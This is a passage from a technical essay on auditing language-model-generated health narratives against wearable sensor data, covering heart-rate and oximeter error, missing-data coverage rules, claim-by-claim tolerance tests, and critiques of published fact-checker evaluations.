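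The term "resting heart rate" is especially ambiguous. In a study funded by Google, Speed and colleagues followed 433 healthy people who wore a Fitbit for up to three months. The lowest resting value averaged 54.5 beats per minute by day and 50.5 at night. A narrative that compares a daytime value from one week with a night-time value from the next could therefore report a fall of four beats per minute in a patient whose heart rate has not changed.

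The definition can also distort a test of the sensor. Dial and colleagues compared Polar's figures with the chest strap's readings from the first four hours, but compared WHOOP's weighted figures with readings from the whole night. Grosicki and Presby (2025), in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence*, object that the WHOOP comparison is not like for like, and cite an earlier finding that heart rate was 3.5 percent lower in deep sleep than in REM sleep. At 60 beats per minute, that is a difference of about 2 beats, slightly more than the average error of 1.78 that Dial and colleagues measured for WHOOP. Grosicki and Presby work for WHOOP, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection seems right, because a mismatch of definitions would look like sensor error.

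Sometimes a calculation can't be repeated even though its definition is public. Dial and colleagues dropped Garmin's resting heart rate from their analysis because neither the watch nor the app shows which 30 minutes were used to calculate it. An auditor can still check that the narrative copied Garmin's number correctly, but it should not present that as a check against the sensor readings.

### When the writer and the auditor share a mistake

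Suppose a function that computes the nightly average treats every missing minute as zero. A patient's watch records 360 of 480 minutes, with an average heart rate of 60, and the function returns 45. The language model receives this figure and writes "average heart rate was 45". If the auditor calls the same function, it also gets 45 as its reference value and accepts the false sentence.

In a shared failure, one fault produces both the false claim and the false reference value that confirms it. Developers can easily introduce this risk by accident, because reusing tested code is normally good practice. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* includes a setup in which the language model receives ready-made flags for abnormal readings, while the benchmark uses rules to derive its own list of abnormal events. If the same code produced both, a mistyped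 threshold would corrupt the summary and the answer key together, and the score would not drop. The paper does not report such a fault.

The fault may also lie in a device that neither team controls. In November 2026, a notice on the website of the FDA, the US medical device regulator, announced a correction to a breathing machine that delivers air through a mask (FDA, *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)*, 2026). A data-handling fault may make certain units report incorrect statistics for the treatment pressure. A narrative based on those incorrect statistics would be wrong, and so would an auditor's reference value if it came from the same summary. Recomputing the statistics from the pressure readings could reveal the fault, if the machine stores the readings and the fault has not affected them.

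The obvious defence is to have someone else write the auditor's calculations from the written definition, without looking at the generator's code. This takes more work, and two programmers can still misread an ambiguous definition in the same way. Test records with known answers take little effort to add. For a made-up night with 120 missing minutes and a constant heart rate of 60, the calculation should return 60 or "not enough data", and a result of 45 reveals the bug. Using a second sensor makes the check more independent still. For part of the VitalAgent benchmark, the correct heart rate comes from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while the system under test receives only the optical signal from the wrist.

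### Raw values or derived features?

Derived features are enough to catch numbers that a model miscopied or invented, but in the dead cooktop battery case, the mistake could be detected only from the raw readings. Using raw readings also has drawbacks.

| | Derived features | Raw values |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few numbers per night, quick to look up | Large files, and a separate calculation for each quantity |
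| Independence | Feature errors pass unnoticed | Feature errors can show up as disagreements |
| Noise | The device or pipeline has usually filtered the readings | The auditor has to do its own filtering, and may get it wrong |

Zhu, Jia and colleagues estimate that one day of a single-channel electrocardiogram, with 250 measurements a second, takes about 43 megabytes. A day of one-minute heart rates at the same precision takes about 3 kilobytes, or 1/15,000 as much. Storage for one patient is affordable either way, but a wearable has to send the data by radio using a small battery. Many consumer devices also do not release the underlying signal.

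Noise is the better reason to compute reference values from features instead of raw readings. The cooktop sensor in X-BCD records temperature, and Civitarese and Bettini used cooking tests to learn which peaks correspond to a meal. An auditor that starts from the raw temperatures needs its own way of finding those peaks. If it counts a peak caused by hot weather as a meal, it will contradict a correct narrative. A disagreement between the two calculations therefore doesn't establish which one is right.

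A sensible compromise for heart rate is to use one-minute values for routine audits and check the underlying signal for claims that might change treatment and for a random sample of the rest. Grosicki and Presby give some evidence that fairly detailed data are enough. When WHOOP gave outside researchers values for every 30 seconds of the night, agreement with an electrocardiogram in 53 people reached 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

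### When the sensor is wrong

Raw readings can be wrong too. Consider a night of 480 one-minute readings with an average of 60 beats per minute. The patient turns over repeatedly, the watch slips, and 12 readings of about 60 become 180. The new average is

(468 × 60 + 12 × 180) / 480 = 63

and the maximum is 180. If the narrative contains the sentence "heart rate peaked at 180", an auditor that uses the readings as they stand will pass it. The average has moved by only 3 beats, so a check on the average might not raise suspicion. The median barely moves, which is a good reason to use it when a claim leaves the choice open, but a claim about a peak does not.

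The auditor could discard readings that coincide with strong movement or that jump by 120 beats within a minute. The remaining 468 readings average 60. The 12 missing minutes hardly affect this average, since any true heart rate between 40 and 180 in those minutes would put the average for the night between 59.5 and 63. But the cleaned record can't show whether the patient's heart really raced during those minutes, so the right verdict on "peaked at 180" is "unverifiable" unless a second sensor covered them.

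Some abnormal heart rhythms begin suddenly and reach 180 beats per minute, so a cleaning rule that deletes every sudden jump would remove some of the events a doctor most wants to know about. The auditor should mark suspect readings and keep the originals for a person to review.

#### Optical heart-rate sensors

Most watches and rings shine light into the skin and detect how the reflected light changes as blood pulses through. This works well at rest. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025) reports an average error of about 2 beats per minute. Dial and colleagues found average errors during sleep ranging from 0.98 for an Oura ring to 1.78 for WHOOP, although their 13 healthy volunteers are a small and favourable group.

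Movement makes heart rate errors much larger. *Impact of Anatomical Placement on the Accuracy of Wearable Heart Rate Monitors* (Moghaddam, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compared wearable monitors with a chest strap in 28 healthy young adults. At rest, every device had an average bias of less than 1 beat per minute. During 30 seconds of burpees and a minute of recovery, the bias of a Garmin watch reached about 33 beats per minute. The volunteers also wore three identical WHOOP bands on one arm. The band on the upper arm was more accurate than those on the forearm and wrist, so a device's error depends on where it is worn as well as on its model.

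The size of the error also depends on the claim. Yun, Ko and Lee (2026), in *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, tested four wrist devices on 70 men lifting weights, with an electrocardiogram as the reference. The Apple Watch's average for the session was off by only 1.81 beats per minute. Immediately after each set, when heart rate changes fastest, the Samsung watch read on average 25.6 beats per minute too low and the Fitbit 19.6. An auditor could trust the Apple Watch for "heart rate averaged 120 during the workout", but should be far more careful with a claim about peak heart rate from the Samsung or the Fitbit.

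A sensor tested on healthy volunteers can seem more accurate than it will be for patients. Vermunicht, Buyck and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and pre-use suitability selection for wrist photoplethysmography-based heart rate monitoring*, monitored 30 people during exercise sessions after treatment for heart disease. They considered a Fitbit accurate enough for a patient if its error stayed below 10 percent for at least 70 percent of the training time, and it met that standard for only two thirds of the patients. Cleaning the sensor, shaving the forearm, taping the device in place or moving it to the inner wrist helped half of the others, though the team considered these measures impractical.

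In a separate part of that study, 10 healthy volunteers performed wrist movements with the Fitbit in two positions. The average error during movement was 20.5 percent with the device one finger's width above the wrist joint and 7.3 percent at three fingers' width. Few monitoring systems record how high up the arm the patient wears the watch.

A more encouraging study, *Accuracy of Apple Watch to Measure Cardiovascular Indices in Patients* (2025), reports excellent correlations for heart rate in 260 men with heart disease, including those with irregular rhythms, at rest and during mild to moderate exercise. But a high correlation doesn't show that the readings are accurate, since a watch that always read 10 beats per minute too low would still correlate perfectly. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring for patients* (2026) covers 15 reviews of 42 devices and finds that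 reviews often rated the same device differently. The Apple Watch received good ratings most consistently.

An average error also hides how much accuracy varies between patients and between readings. *The Validation and Accuracy of Wearable Heart Rate Trackers in Children* (2025) reports an average 24-hour accuracy of 87.4 percent for a sensor shirt worn by children with heart disease, but the figure for individual children ranged from 60.3 to 99.4 percent. *Accuracy of heart rate measurement using AirPods Pro 3* (2026) found an average error of about 2 beats per minute during treadmill exercise, but the limits of agreement were near plus or minus 10, and about 95 percent of the differences are expected to fall within that range. Published error figures can help set a tolerance, but they can't establish that a particular reading was correct.

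#### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through or reflects from tissue. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the device may be less accurate for people with darker skin. Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones* lists poor circulation, tobacco use and nail polish as other possible causes of error, citing a 2021 FDA warning.

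This can affect diagnosis. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by investigators at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep, and sleep studies often judge its severity by the resulting falls in blood oxygen. The investigators identified these breathing events from measured airflow and found that scoring based on oxygen detected roughly 20 percent fewer of them in Black participants than in white participants. A narrative might therefore give the correct number of oxygen falls in the record and still make the illness look milder than it is.

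On 7 January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which is non-binding and marked "not for implementation". According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the draft recommends more participants in accuracy studies, laboratory tests in which volunteers' oxygen falls under controlled conditions, and a standard scale for describing skin tone. On its *Pulse Oximeters* page, the FDA advises people at home not to rely only on an oximeter and to keep track of their symptoms.

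An auditor can do little about this kind of error. The signal may have no jump or gap to detect, and subtracting a fixed amount for patients with dark skin would be a mistake because the error varies from person to person. The auditor can at least describe its result accurately, by writing "agrees with the oximeter record" instead of "oxygen level confirmed." When a reading is close to a treatment threshold, the report should suggest a second measurement.

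#### False alarms

Bedside monitors raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or when software detects a dangerous heart rhythm. A loose electrode or a restless patient can trigger either kind of alarm, so an alarm log is not a reliable record of what happened to the patient. If a narrative contains "three episodes of ventricular tachycardia overnight" because the log has three such alarms, an auditor that counts log entries will confirm the claim even if the alarms were false.

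Checking the heart signal itself is better, but simple rules for doing so also produce false alarms. Zhu, Jia and colleagues tested two ways of detecting atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, in 90.2 hours of recordings from 69 people. During periods without the condition, fixed rules about the intervals between heartbeats produced 4.1 alerts an hour, while a trained model, ECGFounder, produced 0.2. The model issued no new alert for 74 percent of real episodes, compared with 49 percent for the rules, but this partly reflects a setting that suppressed repeated alerts while an earlier one was still open. On separate ten-second windows, the model was better than the rules at recognizing both the presence and the absence of the condition.

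This is a problem for a deterministic auditor, because the trained model is more accurate for a complex rhythm like this one, but a clinician can't follow its reasoning. It seems better to use such a model, and to state that this part of the check is model-based, than to keep less accurate rules because they are easier to read.

### Judging the quality of the signal

A signal-quality index measures how trustworthy a stretch of signal is. A common kind finds the heartbeats in a short window, such as ten seconds, and checks that their rate is physically possible, that no gap between them is too long, and that neighbouring intervals do not differ wildly. It then averages the pulse shapes and measures how closely each pulse resembles the average. Real pulses from one person look much more alike than the bumps caused by a moving wrist. The index may be the average similarity, from 0 to 1, or a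 pass or fail.

Applied to the restless night above, the index would probably reject the 12 minutes at 180, because the supposed heartbeats would have irregular shapes. The auditor can then use a fixed procedure:

1. Compute the quality of every window in the period that the claim covers.
2. Remove the windows that fail, and keep a list of them.
3. If enough good data remain for this type of claim, compute the reference value.
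4. Otherwise return "unverifiable", with the times and the reason.

The last step helps the reader because a nurse who reads "Unverifiable: the watch was moving from 3:04 to 3:16" knows where to look, whereas a check marked only as failed suggests that the narrative is wrong.

No single index works for every quantity. Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, compared a Garmin optical sensor with an electrocardiogram in healthy adults at rest. Heart rate agreed almost perfectly, but heart rate variability from the same sensor was biased and had wide limits of agreement. The results differ because a small error in the timing of each beat nearly cancels out in a count of beats over a minute but directly affects a measure of the differences between intervals. Dial and colleagues were accordingly strict with their chest-strap data, keeping a night only if the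 software had corrected fewer than 5 percent of the beats.

Quality rules can also reject good recordings that show signs of illness. Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between heartbeats irregular, so an index that relies on a steady rhythm may reject recordings from the patients who most need monitoring. Developers have to test the index on abnormal rhythms as well as on noise. There is little evidence about how complete systems handle these problems. Zhu, Jia and colleagues simulated failures of their analysis tools, for example, but left the heart signals unchanged, so their results do not show how well the system handles noisy or missing data.

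### Missing data and minimum coverage

An absence of abnormal readings is reassuring only if the sensor was working. Programs often fail to distinguish normal readings from missing ones. A database query for oxygen readings below 90 percent returns an empty list both when the patient's oxygen was normal all night and when the oximeter was not in use. An auditor that treats these cases alike will confirm "no drops in oxygen overnight" for a patient with no oxygen readings.

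VitalAgent handles missing data well. After an alert for atrial fibrillation, it closes the alert record only when 20 seconds of available data show no sign of the condition. Missing input "is not evidence of recovery", Zhu, Jia and colleagues write. The remote-monitoring benchmark records which measurements were available each day. An auditor needs this record for every channel, preferably minute by minute.

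Missing data are common even among willing participants. Speed and colleagues asked people to wear their Fitbits continuously and required at least eight hours of wear by day and three at night. About 28 percent of days and 31 percent of nights fell short. For six-month averages, *Wearable-derived Sleep Measurements are Associated with Long-COVID in the RECOVER Adult Cohort* (2025) requires only five days of data, with at least three hours of sleep wear. Requiring 14 days did not change the results much. Five nights out of about 180 may be enough to compare large groups of people, but they are a poor basis for telling one patient "your sleep has been stable since spring".

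The amount of data a claim needs depends on its type. Half a night's missing heart rates might leave the average roughly right, but no amount of data outside a gap can show what happened inside it. The following minimums are a reasonable starting point, though a developer should test them on real records:

| Type of claim | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|
| Average for one night | Good readings for 80 percent of the sleep period, and no gap longer than an hour |
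| Average for one week | Five of seven nights that each meet the nightly rule |
| Comparison of two periods | Both periods meet the rule, with similar hours and days covered |
| "No event lasting 30 minutes or more" | No gap of 30 minutes or longer |
| "Never below 90 percent" | Complete coverage at the sensor's normal rate, or a narrower claim about the recorded readings |

The fourth rule follows from the length of the event. If every gap is shorter than 30 minutes, at least part of a 30-minute fall in oxygen will appear in the record. The auditor should then look for low readings next to a gap, because a fall that seems to last 15 minutes may have continued while the signal was missing. Refuting a false claim takes much less data. One stretch of reliable readings at 86 percent contradicts "never below 90", even if the rest of the night is blank.

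Percentages alone can mislead because data do not go missing at random. People take off a watch when they feel ill, and an oximeter is more likely to slip during a restless night, so the missing hours may be the worst ones. Wearing habits also change. A patient who used to wear a watch all day and now wears it only on walks will seem to have a higher daytime heart rate. Civitarese and Bettini acknowledge that some of the changes their software detects may come from sensor faults or altered wear, and suggest adding wear time and sensor uptime to the explanations. An auditor can apply the same idea to comparisons. If coverage fell from 23 hours a day to 6 between the two periods, it should return "unverifiable" even when the averages match the sentence exactly.

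## Comparing each claim with the data

To decide whether a tuple from the narrative agrees with the reference value from the sensor record, the auditor applies a rule that depends on the type of claim. "Heart rate averaged 62" is about a single number, whereas "oxygen stayed normal all night" is about every reading that night, so one abnormal reading can make it false.

### A test for each type of claim

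In this table, *c* is the number in the claim, *r* is the reference value, *b* is the baseline and *δ* is the tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement.

| Type of claim | Example | The claim passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "Heart rate averaged 62" | *c* and *r* differ by at most *δ* |
| Percentage change | "12 percent above baseline" | *c* is within *δ* of 100 × (*r* − *b*) / *b* |
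| Trend | "Heart rate is rising" | The readings climb by more than their usual scatter |
| Duration | "Above 100 for 40 minutes" | There is an interval of 40 minutes, within *δ*, in which every reading exceeds 100 |
| Universal claim | "Oxygen stayed normal all night" | Every reading is in the normal range, and no gap could hide one outside it |

Percentage changes are sensitive to the baseline. If heart rate averaged 61.7 last night, a baseline of 55 gives a rise of 12.2 percent and a baseline of 54 gives 14.3 percent. The percentage change is undefined when the baseline is zero. If a patient's heart rate was never above 100 last week but was above it for 28 minutes this week, any percentage increase the narrative gives for time above 100 is wrong.

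The duration test is too lenient on its own, because a three-hour run above 100 also contains a 40-minute one. Unless the sentence says "at least", the auditor should measure the whole run and compare its length with the claim. The test also needs a rule for short dips. If heart rate falls to 99 for one minute in the middle of a 41-minute episode, the strict test gives two runs of 20 minutes, while a rule that ignores dips of up to two minutes gives one run of 41. Either approach is defensible, but the developer has to choose one before the audit.

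Missing data make a universal claim hard to confirm, but a single counterexample still refutes it. By contrast, one suitable run confirms a duration claim even if the rest of the night is blank, but refuting the claim requires searching the whole night.

Trends are harder to check because "rising" has no agreed definition. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that writes reports on patients' diabetes risk. The system compares the earliest and latest values from the past year and ignores differences within a noise band, whose width depends on the variable. The software described in *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) instead fits a straight line to wearable data and reports a trend only if the slope is at least 2.5 times its standard error, a measure of how much the slope could vary by chance.

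The two methods can disagree. Suppose a patient's nightly heart rates over a week are 56, 55, 57, 56, 55, 56 and 61, and the noise band is 3 beats per minute. The last value is 5 above the first, so the two-point method gives "rising". The fitted line climbs by 0.54 beats a night, only 1.5 times its standard error of 0.36, so the slope method finds no trend. If the rate instead climbed by a steady 0.4 beats a night over the same week, the slope method would find a trend because there is no scatter, but the two-point method would not, because the total rise of 2.4 beats is within the noise band. For monitoring narratives, it seems best to require both a slope that stands out from the scatter and a total change large enough to matter.

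The choice of rule can also affect an evaluation. Kodathala and colleagues found that their software's answers were 14 percentage points more accurate than those of language models that read the whole wearable record. One test question was about a trend, and its reference answer followed the same rule as the software. Excluding that question and the runs in which the language models hit an output limit reduced the advantage to about 7 points.

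Kodathala and colleagues also give some vague words fixed meanings that a program can check, though people may dislike the cut-offs they chose. Their baseline is the median of the last 28 valid days, and they measure how far a new value lies outside the range covered by the middle half of those days. A distance of up to 0.5 times the width of that range is "slightly" above or below usual, up to 1.5 times is "moderately", and anything more is "far". For example, if the middle half of a patient's nightly heart rates falls between 53 and 57 beats per minute, a night at 61.7 is 4.7 beats above the range, or about 1.2 times its width. The claim "slightly above usual" would fail because that night is moderately above usual.

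### Rounding, units and tolerance

An auditor should accept "62" when the reference value is 61.7. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) defines a claim as correct if an admissible rounding of the computed result gives the stated number. A whole number can then match any result up to half a unit away. Both ends of that range should count, because Python's standard rounding function turns 62.5 into 62 while Excel's turns it into 63. Extra decimal places narrow the range, so "61.9" fails against 61.7 although it is closer than "62". For phrases such as "about 60", the developer has to decide in advance whether rounding to the nearest five or ten is admissible.

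The checker should compare readings with a threshold before rounding them. If a patient's lowest oxygen reading was 89.6 percent, "the lowest reading was 90 percent" is acceptable rounding, but "oxygen never fell below 90 percent" is false.

A matching number isn't enough to support a claim. The rules in *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, also check the unit and the type of statistic, so a mean of 62 would not support the claim "median heart rate was 62". Units need particular care when a claim describes a change. A rise of 1 °C is a rise of 1.8 °F, but a program that applies the formula for converting temperatures will return 33.8 °F. A fall in oxygen from 96 to 92 percent is a fall of 4 percentage points, or 4.2 percent of the earlier value.

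Some benchmarks use a relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the number. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models describe time series, allows 5 percent in order to catch meaningful errors while accepting rounding and approximation. *World Models in Words* (2026), which checks what models write about physical scenes, allows 1 percent.

A 5 percent tolerance is dangerous for vital signs, though it may be reasonable for a mixed collection of time series. If a patient has a fever of 38.5 °C, the auditor accepts any claim down to 36.6 °C, which is a normal temperature. If the auditor works in Fahrenheit, it accepts claims down to the equivalent of 35.7 °C, so the verdict can depend on the unit. It would also accept a claim of "90 percent" for an oxygen reading of 86 percent.

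A relative tolerance that allows a small error in an average can also allow a large error in a difference. In the Eight Sleep report that overstated a drop in sleep, the true drop was 69 minutes from an average of 416. A 5 percent error in that average is about 21 minutes, which would change the drop by 30 percent.

A fixed tolerance for each quantity is safer. It should cover rounding and, for durations, an uncertainty of about one reading at each end. It should not normally include the sensor's error. If a watch reads 2 beats per minute too high, the writing system and the auditor both receive the same readings, so a wider tolerance only lets miscopied numbers through. Sensor error matters if the claim and the reference value come from different devices, or if the auditor has to judge whether a small change is real.

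### One night, claim by claim

Suppose a patient wears a smartwatch and an oximeter from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and a language model writes:

"Your heart rate averaged 62, which is 12 percent above your two-week baseline. It stayed above 100 for 40 minutes. Your oxygen was normal all night. The higher heart rate is probably due to an infection."

The auditor finds that the heart-rate record is complete, averages 61.7 beats per minute, and stays above 100 for at most 28 minutes at a time. The average over the previous two weeks was 55.0. Oxygen readings are missing for three of the eight hours, and the rest are in the normal range.

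| Claim | Reference value | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate was 62 | 61.7 | Difference of 0.3, tolerance 0.5 | Passes |
| 12 percent above baseline | 12.2 percent | (61.7 − 55.0) / 55.0 = 0.122 | Passes |
| Above 100 for 40 minutes | 28 minutes | Difference of 12 minutes, tolerance 2 | Contradicted |
| Oxygen normal all night | Normal for five hours | Three hours without readings | Unverifiable |
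| Probably due to an infection | None | No sensor quantity could settle it | Out of scope |

The percentage passes only because the auditor uses the unrounded average. A reader who divides 62 by 55 gets a rise of 12.7 percent and may think the narrative should say 13. The auditor should therefore show the values it used. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system for checking clinical trial reports that has a good format for this. For each numerical rule, the system reports the expected value, the observed value, the tolerance, and the source row and column.

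The 40-minute claim is a serious error because it moves a 28-minute episode past the remote-monitoring benchmark's 30-minute threshold for sustained events. If heart rate rose above 100 for another 12 minutes later that night, the total was 40 minutes, and the model may have received that total and described it as one episode. "Above 100 for a total of 40 minutes" would then pass the check. The auditor can report both durations, but it shouldn't accept the original claim even if the total is 40 minutes, because the claim describes a single episode.

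The oxygen claim may well be true, but nobody can tell from this record, and a general rule about coverage could easily miss the problem. Kodathala and colleagues, for instance, mark a day as low-coverage and exclude it from baselines if less than 60 percent of the expected data are present. That limit is reasonable for an average, but the oximeter recorded 62.5 percent of this night, so an auditor that applied the same limit to the universal claim would have passed it.

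An infection can raise a person's heart rate, but so can alcohol or a hot bedroom, and neither device can detect which one caused the increase.

### How a hospital fact-checker compares claims

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* describes a fairly complete checker of this kind, although it works on hospital summaries. After extracting propositions from a summary and from the patient's health record, it has to find the right pairs to compare. A trained encoder turns each proposition into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of a summary proposition **p** and a record proposition **q**:

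sim(**p**, **q**) = (**p** · **q**) / (|**p**| |**q**|)

The similarity is high when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so "heart attack" can match "myocardial infarction". The program chooses the record proposition with the highest similarity, even if that similarity is low. If the record contains nothing about antibiotics, "patient treated with antibiotics" might match "patient underwent imaging study" with a similarity of 0.3. Zeba and colleagues rely on the next stage to reject such a pair.

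That stage consists of six checks. The sensor examples below are hypothetical.

| Check | What makes a hospital summary fail | A similar failure with sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | It says antibiotics were not prescribed, but the record shows three days of them | "No falls in oxygen", but the record contains one |
| Implication | It mentions pneumonia but omits the antibiotics in the record | It gives 90 minutes of deep sleep on a night when the mat was empty |
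| Temporal order | It says a fever ended before discharge, but the fever lasted until discharge | "Heart rate rose after oxygen fell", but it rose first |
| Mutual exclusivity | It describes a patient as intubated and breathing room air unaided at the same time | It has the patient asleep and out walking at 3 a.m. |
| Numerical match | It gives creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 1.2 when the record has 2.1 | It gives an average heart rate of 72 when the reference value is 62 |
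| Presence | It leaves out an important treatment | It leaves out a 42-minute fall in oxygen |

A proposition that fails any check gets the verdict "Not Supported". The exclusivity check compares statements in the summary with each other. A similar rule for sleep stages would have needed no sensor data to catch the X-BCD paragraph in which the stages added up to more time than the patient spent in bed.

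#### What the scores mean

Zeba and colleagues tested the checker on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries. Precision was 0.8904 and recall was 0.8234. The F1 score, which combines the two and is high only when both are high, was 0.8556.

These figures look like evidence that the checker catches 82 percent of errors, but they aren't. The positive class is "Supported", so recall is the share of *correct* propositions that the checker accepts. The paper reports 2,340 true positives and 288 false positives, and the remaining counts follow from the recall and the total:

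| | Checker accepts | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | 2,340 | 502 | 2,842 |
| Not supported by the record | 288 | 656 | 944 |

The checker flagged 656 (69.5 percent) of the 944 extracted propositions that were unsupported. The paper reports this catch rate as specificity. The checker also flagged 502 correct propositions, so a clinician who looked into every flag would find that 43 percent were false alarms.

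The F1 score is even less informative than this suggests. A checker that accepted every proposition without looking at the record would catch no errors, but it would have a precision of 0.751 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.858, slightly better than the real checker's. The real checker is more accurate, at 79.1 percent against 75.1 percent. Zeba and colleagues also compare their accuracy with 78.6 percent for a system based on Claude 2, a model from 2023, but a difference of half a percentage point is too small to mean much on a sample of this size.

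The counts work out to about nine unsupported propositions per summary, yet two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries consistent with the patients' records and gave 65 of the 104 the top score for factual accuracy, "fully supported". If those 65 contained no unsupported propositions, the other 39 would have about 24 each, or two thirds of the propositions in an average summary. The standard for single propositions was probably much stricter than for whole summaries.

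Zeba and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time to see how much each contributes. Without the numerical check, for example, precision fell to 0.747 and recall to 0.656. But recall shouldn't fall if failing any check is enough for rejection, because removing a check can't make the program reject a correct proposition that it accepted before. If the positive class was "Not Supported" in this experiment, recall shouldn't rise when a check is removed, yet several of the recall values are higher than the full system's 0.695. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for which checks matter most.

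#### What would have to change for sensor data

The numerical check requires exact equality, which makes sense for a prescribed dose because a summary should copy it unchanged. On the example night, it would reject both correct claims, since 62 does not equal 61.7 and 12 does not equal 12.2, so a sensor auditor needs the tolerances above.

The implication and exclusivity checks depend on rules that people write by hand, and medicine has many exceptions. One implication rule is that pneumonia implies antibiotics, but pneumonia can be viral. Another is that mechanical ventilation implies intubation, but some patients receive ventilation through a mask. Zeba and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cover rare and specialized conditions less well. Rules about sensors can be more reliable when they follow from arithmetic or physics, such as the rule that deep sleep can't last longer than total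 sleep.

The encoder is a neural network whose matches are repeatable, but a clinician can't see why it paired one proposition with another. A bad match can also cause a wrong verdict. Suppose the record contains a heart rate of 62 on Monday and 71 on Tuesday, and the summary gives 62 for Tuesday. If the encoder gives more weight to the number than to the day, it will match the claim with Monday's reading, and the numerical check will pass. A sensor auditor can skip this matching step because the tuple already names the channel, calculation and period, so the program can compute the reference value directly.

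The reference also comes from the health record rather than raw signals. If a nurse enters the wrong blood pressure, the checker will confirm a summary that repeats it. The same extraction program processes both the summary and the record, so the checker may miss an error that affects both in the same way, just as an auditor may miss errors it shares with the writing system.

Finally, "Not Supported" would cover the 40-minute error, the missing oxygen data and the guess about infection on the example night, though readers need to tell these apart. The test is useful evidence that fixed rules can find many errors in medical text, but its 69.5 percent result does not predict performance on monitoring narratives.

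### A rule check that rejected nothing

In *Peak-Detector*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come much closer to sensor data. They trained a language model to find heartbeats in four types of signal, including electrocardiograms and the vibrations that a heartbeat sends through a bed, and to explain its choices. To create training examples, they gave a larger "teacher" model, such as GPT-4o, a list of all the candidate peaks in a signal and the correct answers. They then prompted it to explain why the correct peaks were heartbeats and the others were not.

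A program then checked every explanation against fixed rules. The list of heartbeats had to match the correct answers, and every timestamp in the text had to appear in the candidate list. Peak heights and the intervals between beats had to match the data within a small tolerance, and the text had to follow a template. The program was set to discard any explanation that broke a rule, but its rejection rate was 0 percent. People then reviewed a random sample of 250 explanations per dataset. They rated 91.7 percent as accurate and clear, 8.3 percent as correct but vague, and none as incorrect.

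This is good evidence that a capable model can copy numbers reliably when they are in its input. It is weak evidence that the checker works, because a checker that can't detect errors would also flag none. If a checker catches a share *k* of errors and flags none of *n* claims, the true error rate is below about 3 / (*k* × *n*), with 95 percent confidence. Nobody can calculate this limit without measuring *k*. For 1,000 claims, the limit is 0.3 percent if the checker catches 95 percent of errors, but 6 percent if it catches 5 percent.

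The rules also cover only some kinds of claim. A sample explanation from the teacher describes a peak with a height of 3.031 as the second highest overall, although it also lists peaks of 3.200 and 3.164. All three heights are correct, so they pass the height rule, and no rule covers rankings. The explanation also describes heart rates in the low sixties as abnormally slow, although doctors usually use that description only for rates below 60.

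The 0 percent applies only to the teacher's explanations, not to the trained model's own. In the matching sample, the trained model gives the range of true peaks as 2.915 to 3.200, but six of the 11 peaks it lists are below 2.915, including one at 2.302. It also places a rejected peak 0.54 seconds after the previous heartbeat, although the gap between its own timestamps is 0.64 seconds. Li and colleagues gave the trained model's explanations a score of 98.1 for faithfulness to the signal, so these errors may be unusual. But a rule that compared every stated range and interval with the listed peaks would catch them easily.

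Rule checks can reject many texts when the writer has more freedom. Santillana (2026), in *Pitwall*, used a rule check to select training texts for a system that writes live commentary on Formula 1 races. Every claim about positions, gaps, tyres and so on had to agree with the state of the race, and only 81.9 percent of the 3,045 model-written texts passed. Such checks also depend on the extractor that finds the claims. Santillana cites earlier work in which scores became meaningless because the extractor found few claims, and a text with no extracted claims cannot fail.

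In *World Models in Words*, rules and a language model judge together flagged 813 errors, 6.8 times as many as the rules alone. The combined count includes anything that either one flagged, so some of the difference may be false alarms from the judge. Still, a low count from rules alone does not mean that a text is free of errors.

The natural remedy is to put known errors into the text and count how many the auditor finds. Shueh and colleagues test their checks this way, and separately measure how often the checks raise false alarms on clean reports. In one example, they changed a report so that it described a patient's fasting glucose as rising when the data showed it was stable. The trend check flagged the change, and the report passed the other 11 checks. Li and colleagues could have altered a few hundred timestamps, heights and intervals in the same way. The test would also need harder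 errors, such as false rankings and correct numbers attached to the wrong night, because an auditor that finds every swapped digit may still miss the mistakes that language models make.

### The catch rate as a product

An error has to pass through several stages before an auditor can flag it. A sensor quantity has to be able to settle the claim, the extractor has to turn the claim into a correct tuple, and the comparison has to detect the disagreement. The catch rate is therefore a product:

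catch rate = share of errors that are checkable × share of those extracted × share of those detected

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of false or unsupported claims are checkable, extraction turns 93% of those into tuples, and the comparison flags 95% of the tuples. The auditor then flags about 53 of every 100 false or unsupported claims. Of the 47 it misses, 40 were not checkable, about four were lost in extraction and about three were missed in the comparison.

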